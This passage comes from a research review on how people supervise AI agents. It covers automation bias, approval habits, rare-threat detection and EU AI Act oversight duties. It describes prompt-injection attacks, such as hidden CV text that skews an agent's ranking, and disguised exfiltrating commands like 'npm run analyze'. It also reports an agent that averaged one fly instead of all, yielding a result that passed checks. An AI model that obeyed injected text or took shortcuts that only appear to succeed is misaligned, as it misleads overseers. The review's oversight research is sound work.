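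The last claim in the table describes a feedback loop. Tired users quickly approve plans that sound convincing. If a company treats those approvals as signs of success when it trains the agent, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users are then less likely to read carefully, so their next approvals are even worse. This is plausible, but it depends on companies training on such approvals without checking their quality. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies are moving towards feedback from AI models, which would give users' approvals a smaller role in the loop.

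They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt Claude more often is at least compatible with adaptation.

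### Measures for developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate friction. A product could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption an approval rests on. It could also group related actions for review and use software to check anything that needs no judgement. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop targets that reward output volume over careful review.

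Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of systems, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on agents. Their own two proposals are to track whether users ask for more information when the stakes rise, and to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them, then giving users who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling users about the tests might protect their trust in the agent, but they could then mistake a real error for a test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

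Another proposal is that the person supervising an agent should not benefit from approving its work. This removes a motive to approve actions carelessly, but it also takes the decision away from the person who knows what the request meant. An independent reviewer might have to ask the user whether the agent may delete four old branches of a project. Most of the measures for employers also can't help someone like Summer Yue, who was running an agent on her own computer.

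Lack of authority is a separate problem from lack of skill. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not consider tools for predicting reoffending particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that neither this behavior nor errors caused by an unreasonable workload are automation bias. Teaching people about bias won't help those who already doubt the system but would face consequences for overruling it.

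More time may help supervisors less than expected. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples. The experts abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one from the AI in 38 of the 560 estimates they made with AI advice (about 7%). Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

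### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, examines what supervision involves for people who do have expertise. It reports fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on routine laboratory analysis. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the two works are not independent.

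One task used recordings of fruit flies exposed to a light that turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded, and found the error only when they audited the steps behind the answer.

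Such audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Audits also take place after the work is finished, so they can't prevent harm the agent has already done.

Passi and Singh describe a simple plot that the lead researcher used to check an analysis of flies' leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines for the two legs should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot could miss a smaller error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent moving data between them could shift every label by one video frame, and the code would still run and the plot would still look plausible. The example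 shows what a useful cue for real-time monitoring might look like, but it is weak evidence about whether people would notice such a cue during a run, because the team did not watch its agents continuously.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team compared short prompts, which gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, with long ones that also supplied intermediate steps and helper code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. A long prompt could have told the agent to average each fly separately if someone had foreseen the shortcut. But specifying every such detail would remove much of the benefit of delegating, and it could also make the test meaningless because the scientists would have solved the problem for the agent.

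Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its actions and intermediate steps, as well as its output.
- **Control** over the tools, data and actions available to it.
- **Intervention** in time to stop or correct a failure.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. In the products the researchers observed, companies tended to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes to control the agent, but gave less support for knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. They want employers to decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand a rerun, and to give those people time for the work. Otherwise users may become what the researcher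 Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

The fly example supports the claim that an individual user needs more than a finished result and an instruction to check it. These scientists had the expertise and the records, and examining agents was their job, yet they were initially satisfied with the result. But the fieldwork did not measure whether using agents had made anyone less skilled.

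### Patriot and AEGIS

The strongest evidence for blaming organisations would be similar technology leading to different behaviour under different management. Kahn and colleagues offer the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS as an example. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and help to identify them. In their most automated modes, both can fire without human action, although a person can halt the engagement.

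The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Critics said the training relied on rote drills instead of developing judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people were killed. A human operator had confirmed the engagement in some of the incidents, so requiring approval was not enough to prevent the error. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to an organisation that had taught its operators to react quickly and trust the system.

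The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the AEGIS system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn and colleagues treat this as the opposite of automation bias, because the crew disregarded a system that was right.

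The comparison shows that organisations can give the people supervising similar machines very different roles, but not how much this affected automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for either system, and the Army and Navy faced different threats. The 1991 manual also came after the Vincennes disaster and may reflect its lessons. The claim that Patriot's operators trusted the system without question is also open to doubt. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigations found that the operators had noticed that some of its displays were wrong but followed its classification anyway.

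### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. An agent that organizes an email inbox would generally not count as high-risk, even if it could delete every message.

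Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- "remain aware" of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
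- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must also verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks might avoid the problem in Skitka's experiment, where two students sharing a cockpit caught no more errors than one.

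The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These requirements are close to what Passi and Singh recommend, although the article doesn't specify how much time or training is enough.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended text in the Institute's *Article 113* applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law.

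### Why awareness may change little

A provider could try to satisfy the rule on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the rule as only a duty to notify people. Skitka's results with "Verify" labels and training suggest notifying people would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 14 as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely, because the article requires effective oversight.

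Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of providers. A provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and much of the training. They think deployers plausibly share the duty when the two articles are read together, but this isn't explicit in the text. People who use an agent for private purposes don't count as deployers.

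Providers might also encourage overseers to reject too many AI outputs, because the law covers reliance on AI as a bias but not excessive distrust of it. These mistakes would harm the deployer and the people whom a correct output would have helped.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval rarely proves bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Sometimes people also disagree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, yet an overseer might reasonably consider such small numbers weak evidence of unfairness.

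For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, such as by checking timestamps for signs that people approved decisions too quickly to have read them. Planted errors could provide more direct evidence, since the employer would know where the errors were and could count how often its staff caught them.

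## Which harmful actions people miss, and how rarity matters

Researchers also plant known errors and count how many of them people catch to study which of an agent's mistakes its users miss. People might miss a harmful action because they trust the agent, because harmful actions are so rare that they don't expect one, because the action looks ordinary, or because they lack the skill to recognise it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and several experiments from 2026 help to tell the causes apart.

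### Silent defects in code that passed its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the other two the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

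Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each kind per round. They resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Success depended heavily on the defect:

| What the code was for | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Listing who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
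| Showing the current status of machines | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Ordering a waiting list | Kept a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merging duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 |
| Totalling members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

Rarity is a poor explanation for these misses, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks. The spread from 8% to 75% suggests that much depended on how well the defect was hidden. A member who pays $50 and gets $50 back should have a total of zero, and many people would think to test that case. The timetable error appeared only if one class ended exactly when the next began.

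Participants' confidence did not indicate which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task and found that participants had done some checking in most of the 43 failures. In six failures, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone. In 23, they did something generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. So in about two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. One participant said of the supplied checks and test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In five other failures, the participant tested a requirement that the agent had not broken. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't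 recognise it, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

### Skill, time and the effect of a visible failure

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who use agents regularly may learn how to get work out of them without learning where that work is likely to be wrong.

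Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't prove that spending longer would have helped on the unsuccessful tasks. Participants also spent 62% of their time on successful tasks without typing, compared with 43% on unsuccessful ones, and may have been reading or thinking. Measurements of eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate successes from failures.

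Dissanayake and colleagues had reason to expect that an obvious failure would make people more careful, because in interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

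The researchers call this result only suggestive because the second group had just six people. If a visible failure raised people's vigilance only briefly, their success rate should then have returned to its usual level. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects overall, which would be about four of the 11. The drop to one suggests that chance or harder tasks contributed, unless a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start.

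The improvement between rounds is based on more data. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done against fuller tests. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round (about 91% of tasks in both), but their checks more often led them to the defect. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. Participants' average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly after they learned that they had missed errors, from 4.17 to 4.09.

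### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

In a browser game published in 2026, players approve or refuse an AI coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but some kinds were much easier to catch than others:

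| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package whose name imitates a trusted one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Reading the user's cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed the command "npm run analyze" most often, approving it 64.7% of the time. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and here that script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats hidden behind familiar script names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code.

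Players also refused many safe commands. They blocked 59% of requests to use a company's internal source of software packages, 45% of requests to clear old build files, and 43% of requests to stop a program occupying a network port. The command to clear build files starts with "rm -rf", as does the command that wipes a computer. Many players seem to have judged commands by their appearance, which would explain why they blocked a routine clean-up and allowed a theft with a harmless name.

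Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but only 20.8% of plays ended with every threat caught and no more than a fifth of the safe commands blocked.

Trust and rarity can explain little of what happened in the game, because the players knew that the agent might have turned hostile and about one command in three was a threat. Disguise, lack of knowledge and haste are more likely causes.

The game has limits, several of which its author points out. Players had only seconds to decide, a wrong answer froze the game for a moment, and nothing real was at stake. They chose to play, some after reading about the game on the technology forum Hacker News, so they may know more about security than most users. They also lacked knowledge that a real user would have. For example, 45.9% approved a request to read a settings file in which some developers keep passwords, but someone working on their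 own computer would know whether their file contained any.

### Trust in agents that attackers had compromised

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested 303 people on ordinary jobs such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs or answering email. Each person did three jobs with the help of an AI agent, which the researchers had compromised in all three. For instance, one CV contained hidden text that made the agent rank that candidate higher. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. When the only protection was a disclaimer at the start, the rate of noticing was 8.6%, even with "unsure" counted as noticing.

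People who reported little trust in the agent's answers during a task noticed 23.2% of the attacks, while those who reported more trust noticed 7.0%. Trust may have stopped people from checking, or noticing something odd may have lowered their trust. Measuring trust before the tasks avoids this ambiguity, but the results were mixed. In one analysis, people with high and low initial trust noticed attacks at almost the same rate (8.3% and 8.2%). In another, people who noticed an attack had started with slightly lower trust, at 3.68 out of 5 against 3.96.

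Technical skill did not help here. With the disclaimer alone, professionals with advanced programming expertise noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants 9.6%. Li, Dai and colleagues suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output but trusted its process. That may be why skill helped in one experiment and not in the other. A good programmer can find a refund error by reading or testing code, but knowing how to program doesn't reveal that a CV contained hidden instructions. Users need skill at detecting the particular kind of failure, which general competence may not provide.

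### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity can make people miss things they would otherwise see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. For an AI agent, prevalence is the share of its actions that are anomalous.

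Experts are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists who read breast X-rays missed 30% of a set of cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, the difference can't be explained by how hard they were to see or by a lack of skill.

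People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare, even if they often find other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a user who regularly stops an agent from deleting the wrong files might still approve its first attempt to send out a password.

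Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets became rare, people demanded more evidence before calling something a target and gave up searching sooner, but their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that low prevalence made people much more inclined to answer "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in their ability to discriminate. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

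A rival explanation is that people stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people do 1,420 searches each, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, prevalence explained little about the misses once they accounted for mind wandering. They don't conclude that prevalence has no effect of its own, since that would be hard to reconcile with two decades of research. The study also relied on people's reports of their own mind wandering, which may be imperfect.

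In some misses, the user may simply have pressed the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people respond faster when targets are rare and can correct many of the resulting misses if given the chance. A permission prompt usually offers no such chance, because the agent runs the command as soon as the user approves it.

All of this evidence comes from studies in which people looked at pictures, and the effect may differ in size when people supervise agents. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Without that feedback, the shift reversed in some classification experiments, and people widened the category as its members became rarer. Users seldom find out whether an approval was correct, which might protect them a little. But when a command runs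 without visible trouble, they may take that as confirmation that they were right to approve it.

### How rarity changes the best decision

Signal detection theory explains why people should catch a smaller share of bad actions as those actions become rarer, even if their skill stays the same. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work.

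Suppose that each action an agent takes gives its user some level of suspicion, x, and that the user refuses the action when x passes a threshold. Suspicion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for acceptable actions and a higher mean, d′, for anomalous ones. The value d′ measures how well the user can tell the two kinds of action apart, and is the same measure that rose with Hossain and colleagues' fuller approval screens.

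To find the best threshold, compare how likely a given level of suspicion is under each curve. If anomalous actions make up a share p of the total, the user does best to refuse whenever that level is more than β times as likely for an anomalous action as for an acceptable one, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The ratio of the two curves at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β gives a threshold of x = d′/2 + ln β/d′. The share of anomalous actions that lie above the threshold is then

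hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β/d′)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. The false alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − ln β/d′). For a user with a d′ of 1.5, the results are:

| Share of actions that are anomalous | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Equal | 62% | 12% |
| 1% | Equal | 1% | Under 0.01% |
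| 1% | 50 times as high | 62% | 11% |

The user is equally skilled in every row. In the second row they catch almost no threats, but their decisions are still the best ones for someone who minds a needless refusal as much as a missed threat, because when 99 actions in 100 are acceptable, even a rather suspicious one is probably fine.

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best hit rate returns to about 62%. Out of 1,000 actions, ten of them anomalous, the user would then catch about six of the anomalous ones but also refuse about 113 acceptable ones. Few people would tolerate an agent that they had to stop needlessly that often.

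These figures are illustrative and not fitted to any experiment. Real users don't know p, and few could say how many needless refusals they would accept to avoid one missed threat. The formula also assumes that the user considers every action. Someone who approves without reading has a d′ of zero, and moving the threshold can't help them tell good actions from bad.

Still, the theory gives calibrated trust a more exact meaning. In these terms, a user who relies too much on an agent has a threshold that is wrong for the stakes, while a user who can't recognise a bad action has a low d′. Warning about the consequences might help the first user, but the second needs more knowledge or a clearer display.

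### Why players caught more than paid testers

Players of the browser game caught about two-thirds of the threats, whereas Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Rarity is an obvious candidate for the difference, since each tester met one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones. According to the formula, a change in prevalence of that size could produce an even larger gap between equally skilled people. But the two studies differed in many other ways:

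| | Browser game | Tester study |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | About 34% of those shown | One per session |
| What people knew | They were looking for threats | Someone was evaluating them, but not on what |
| Other work | None | A coding task |
| Pace | Against the clock, with penalties for mistakes | A working session |
| Type of danger | From obvious to well disguised | Clearly dangerous |
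| People | Volunteers who chose to play | Professional testers, paid to take part |

The players may have done better than the testers because of differences in what they knew and what else they had to do. Players only had to find threats, while testers were trying to finish some code. Time pressure and disguised threats can't explain the players' better results, because both should have made the game harder.

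Other experiments suggest that people's expectations may matter more than how often bad actions occur. Every job in the study of compromised agents involved an attack, yet hardly anyone noticed, and the researchers had deliberately kept participants focused on the job. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, whose task was to judge whether requests were acceptable, refused between 45% and 76% of the malicious ones. But comparing studies with such different tasks gives only weak evidence. A better experiment would give everyone the same commands and instructions and vary only the share of commands that were dangerous, which none of these studies of AI agents did.

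Without a false alarm rate, we also can't tell from the testers' catch rate whether they set a high threshold or failed to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused harmless commands as often as Claude Code's users reject permission prompts (3%), their d′ would have been about 0.8. This is low for commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, and it would suggest that many testers weren't really reading the prompts. Rarity would then be only part of the explanation, unless it was also why they had stopped reading.

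### Attempts to counter the prevalence effect

Researchers have had limited success in getting people to find rare targets more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Making people respond more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a related method, in which researchers mix known test targets into the search.

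An agent's developer could imitate the bursts in Wolfe's experiments with a short practice session full of bad requests. Users would probably have to repeat the practice, and they might start refusing more acceptable actions as well. People in those experiments also already knew how to recognise the targets, so practice with obvious deletions might not help a user who doesn't know that a familiar script name can hide a harmful action.

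Raising the stakes should have a similar effect in theory, because it lowers β. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. People may therefore adjust to the stakes less than the formula implies they should. A user who knows that a leaked password would be a disaster could still be guided mainly by the fact that it has never happened.

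Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote can fail to reduce misses when each reviewer misses more than half of the bad actions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people labelled cases, some individually and some with their answers pooled. Pooling generally reduced errors. But in one version, where only 10% of cases contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more answers did not reduce those misses. If each of three independent reviewers misses 60% of bad actions, a majority vote misses about 65%. Letting any one reviewer block an action would cut the misses to about 22%, but any reviewer's false alarm would also stop the agent.

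## Whether approvals rise from earned trust or fading attention

People who use an agent for months often approve more of what it does. Experienced Claude Code users, for example, let it run without manual approval more often than new users did. This may be because the agent has earned their trust or because they have stopped checking its actions.

If trust is earned, approvals should rise as the agent's work improves and fall if a new version is worse. If attention fades, people check less closely with repetition, whether or not the work improves. This is habituation, which also happens with repeated security warnings. Workload is a third explanation, since someone with too many requests to read will check each one less closely, and should check more closely again once the queue shrinks.

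An approval rate can't tell these explanations apart. If p is the share of an agent's changes that are bad, h the share of bad changes that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good changes that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)

The rate goes up if p falls because the agent has improved, but also if h falls because the reviewer has stopped paying attention. In this made-up example, the reviewer always rejects 2% of good changes:

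| | Bad changes | Bad changes caught | Approval rate | Bad changes approved, per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 92.2% | 4.0 |
| The agent improves | 5% | 60% | 95.1% | 2.0 |
| Attention fades | 10% | 31% | 95.1% | 6.9 |
| Both happen | 5% | 40% | 96.1% | 3.0 |

The approval rate is the same whether the agent improves or the reviewer pays less attention, but more than three times as many bad changes get through when the reviewer is inattentive. Evidence that people check less doesn't show which of the two has happened, because it can be sensible to check a reliable agent less.

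### Repeat reviewers of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for changes within individual reviewers. They used records from GitHub, a website where developers share code and review each other's work. A person or an agent submits a change as a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or only comment. The study covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

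| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% did not change. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours.

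Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains these results. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.556). The researchers argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. But better code gives reviewers fewer faults to comment on, so the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved.

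The way the study counts approvals also accounts for some of the correlation. A review that only comments counts as a non-approval, so a reviewer who clicks "approve" instead of commenting both raises the approval rate and lowers the number of comments. About nine points of the 14.5-percentage-point rise in the approval rate came from a decline in reviews that neither approved nor requested changes. But requests for changes also halved. Among reviews that either approved or requested changes, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%, which the counting method does not easily explain.

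The longer delay is harder to interpret. Reflexive approval should be quick, but the delay includes the time a pull request spends waiting before anyone opens it. Reviewers may have built up a backlog, which would support the workload explanation. The study did not measure backlogs or reading time, though, and longer delays did not reliably go with more approvals.

### The comparison with human-written code

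Reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues checked this by collecting 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human-written code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code, which reached 41.7% in July.

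General leniency therefore can't explain the rise, but better agents could. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and human programmers had no comparable improvement. People may also have started giving agents the easier jobs and keeping the harder ones, which would push the approval rates for agents and humans apart. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but changes of the same size can differ a lot in difficulty. Too few reviewers had enough data from both early and late months to compare the same people over time.

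Yu and colleagues also found that among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by about nine points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers changed rather than one agent. Among all repeat reviewers, however, the rise was 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's was clearly above zero. Several agents could also have improved at once. The study did not measure whether the agents' code had fewer faults by the end, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra approvals would be rational if it did.

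A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), examined 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. The comments stayed about as varied, as specific about the code and as likely to ask for something as before. This counts slightly against fading attention, which might have made the comments vaguer and more repetitive. However, a reviewer who approves without reading leaves no comment to analyse.

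The follow-up names the rate of defects found after approval as the cleanest test. That rate would help, but it could also mislead. In the last row of the made-up example, the agent makes half as many errors while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. Fewer bad changes get through than at the start, so the defect rate would fall even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors.

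### Developers who had heard of incidents

Earned trust should weaken when people learn of failures. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 201 who answered the relevant question, 147 (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. The developers also reported how often they approved seven kinds of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among those who knew of an incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

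Developers who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the odds of often approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among those who knew of an incident or worrying practice (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The difference is smaller when measured as the share of people rather than the odds. In the unadjusted figures, the share who often approved without close review was about 1.6 times as high.

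The survey doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because it questioned everyone once and can't establish which came first. Developers who delegate riskier work might both encounter more incidents and face more approval requests, and the adjustment doesn't account for the kind of work or the number of requests. Some developers may instead rely on watching the agent's output and intervening when needed, as 57% of the whole sample said they did. Others may work in restricted environments where a bad approval can do little damage.

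Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that approval habits respond to evidence of risk. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. The activity would presumably matter more if people adjusted their trust to the stakes and to what agents do well.

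The survey gives some support for workload as an explanation. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks were somewhat more likely to agree (correlation of 0.236). Wu, Wermke and colleagues leave open whether demanding supervision causes such approvals or such approvals make supervision more demanding.

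### What practitioners say about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about their permission decisions and found support for all three explanations. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the permission questions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 31.8% said they stepped back after an agent had worked reliably. In addition, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information to read.

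One interviewee gave three reasons for paying less attention: the agent had performed well several times, there were too many requests to go through, and so many were similar that "I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver some work, read nothing, and shipped the code after a test succeeded. A third had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

People also remained selective. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. If these answers are accurate, habituation can't have affected every request equally. But 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, while only 48% said they read the requests carefully, so people may overstate their own attention. Someone who has stopped noticing familiar requests may also sincerely say that the agent earned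 their trust.

### Reports of agents misusing files

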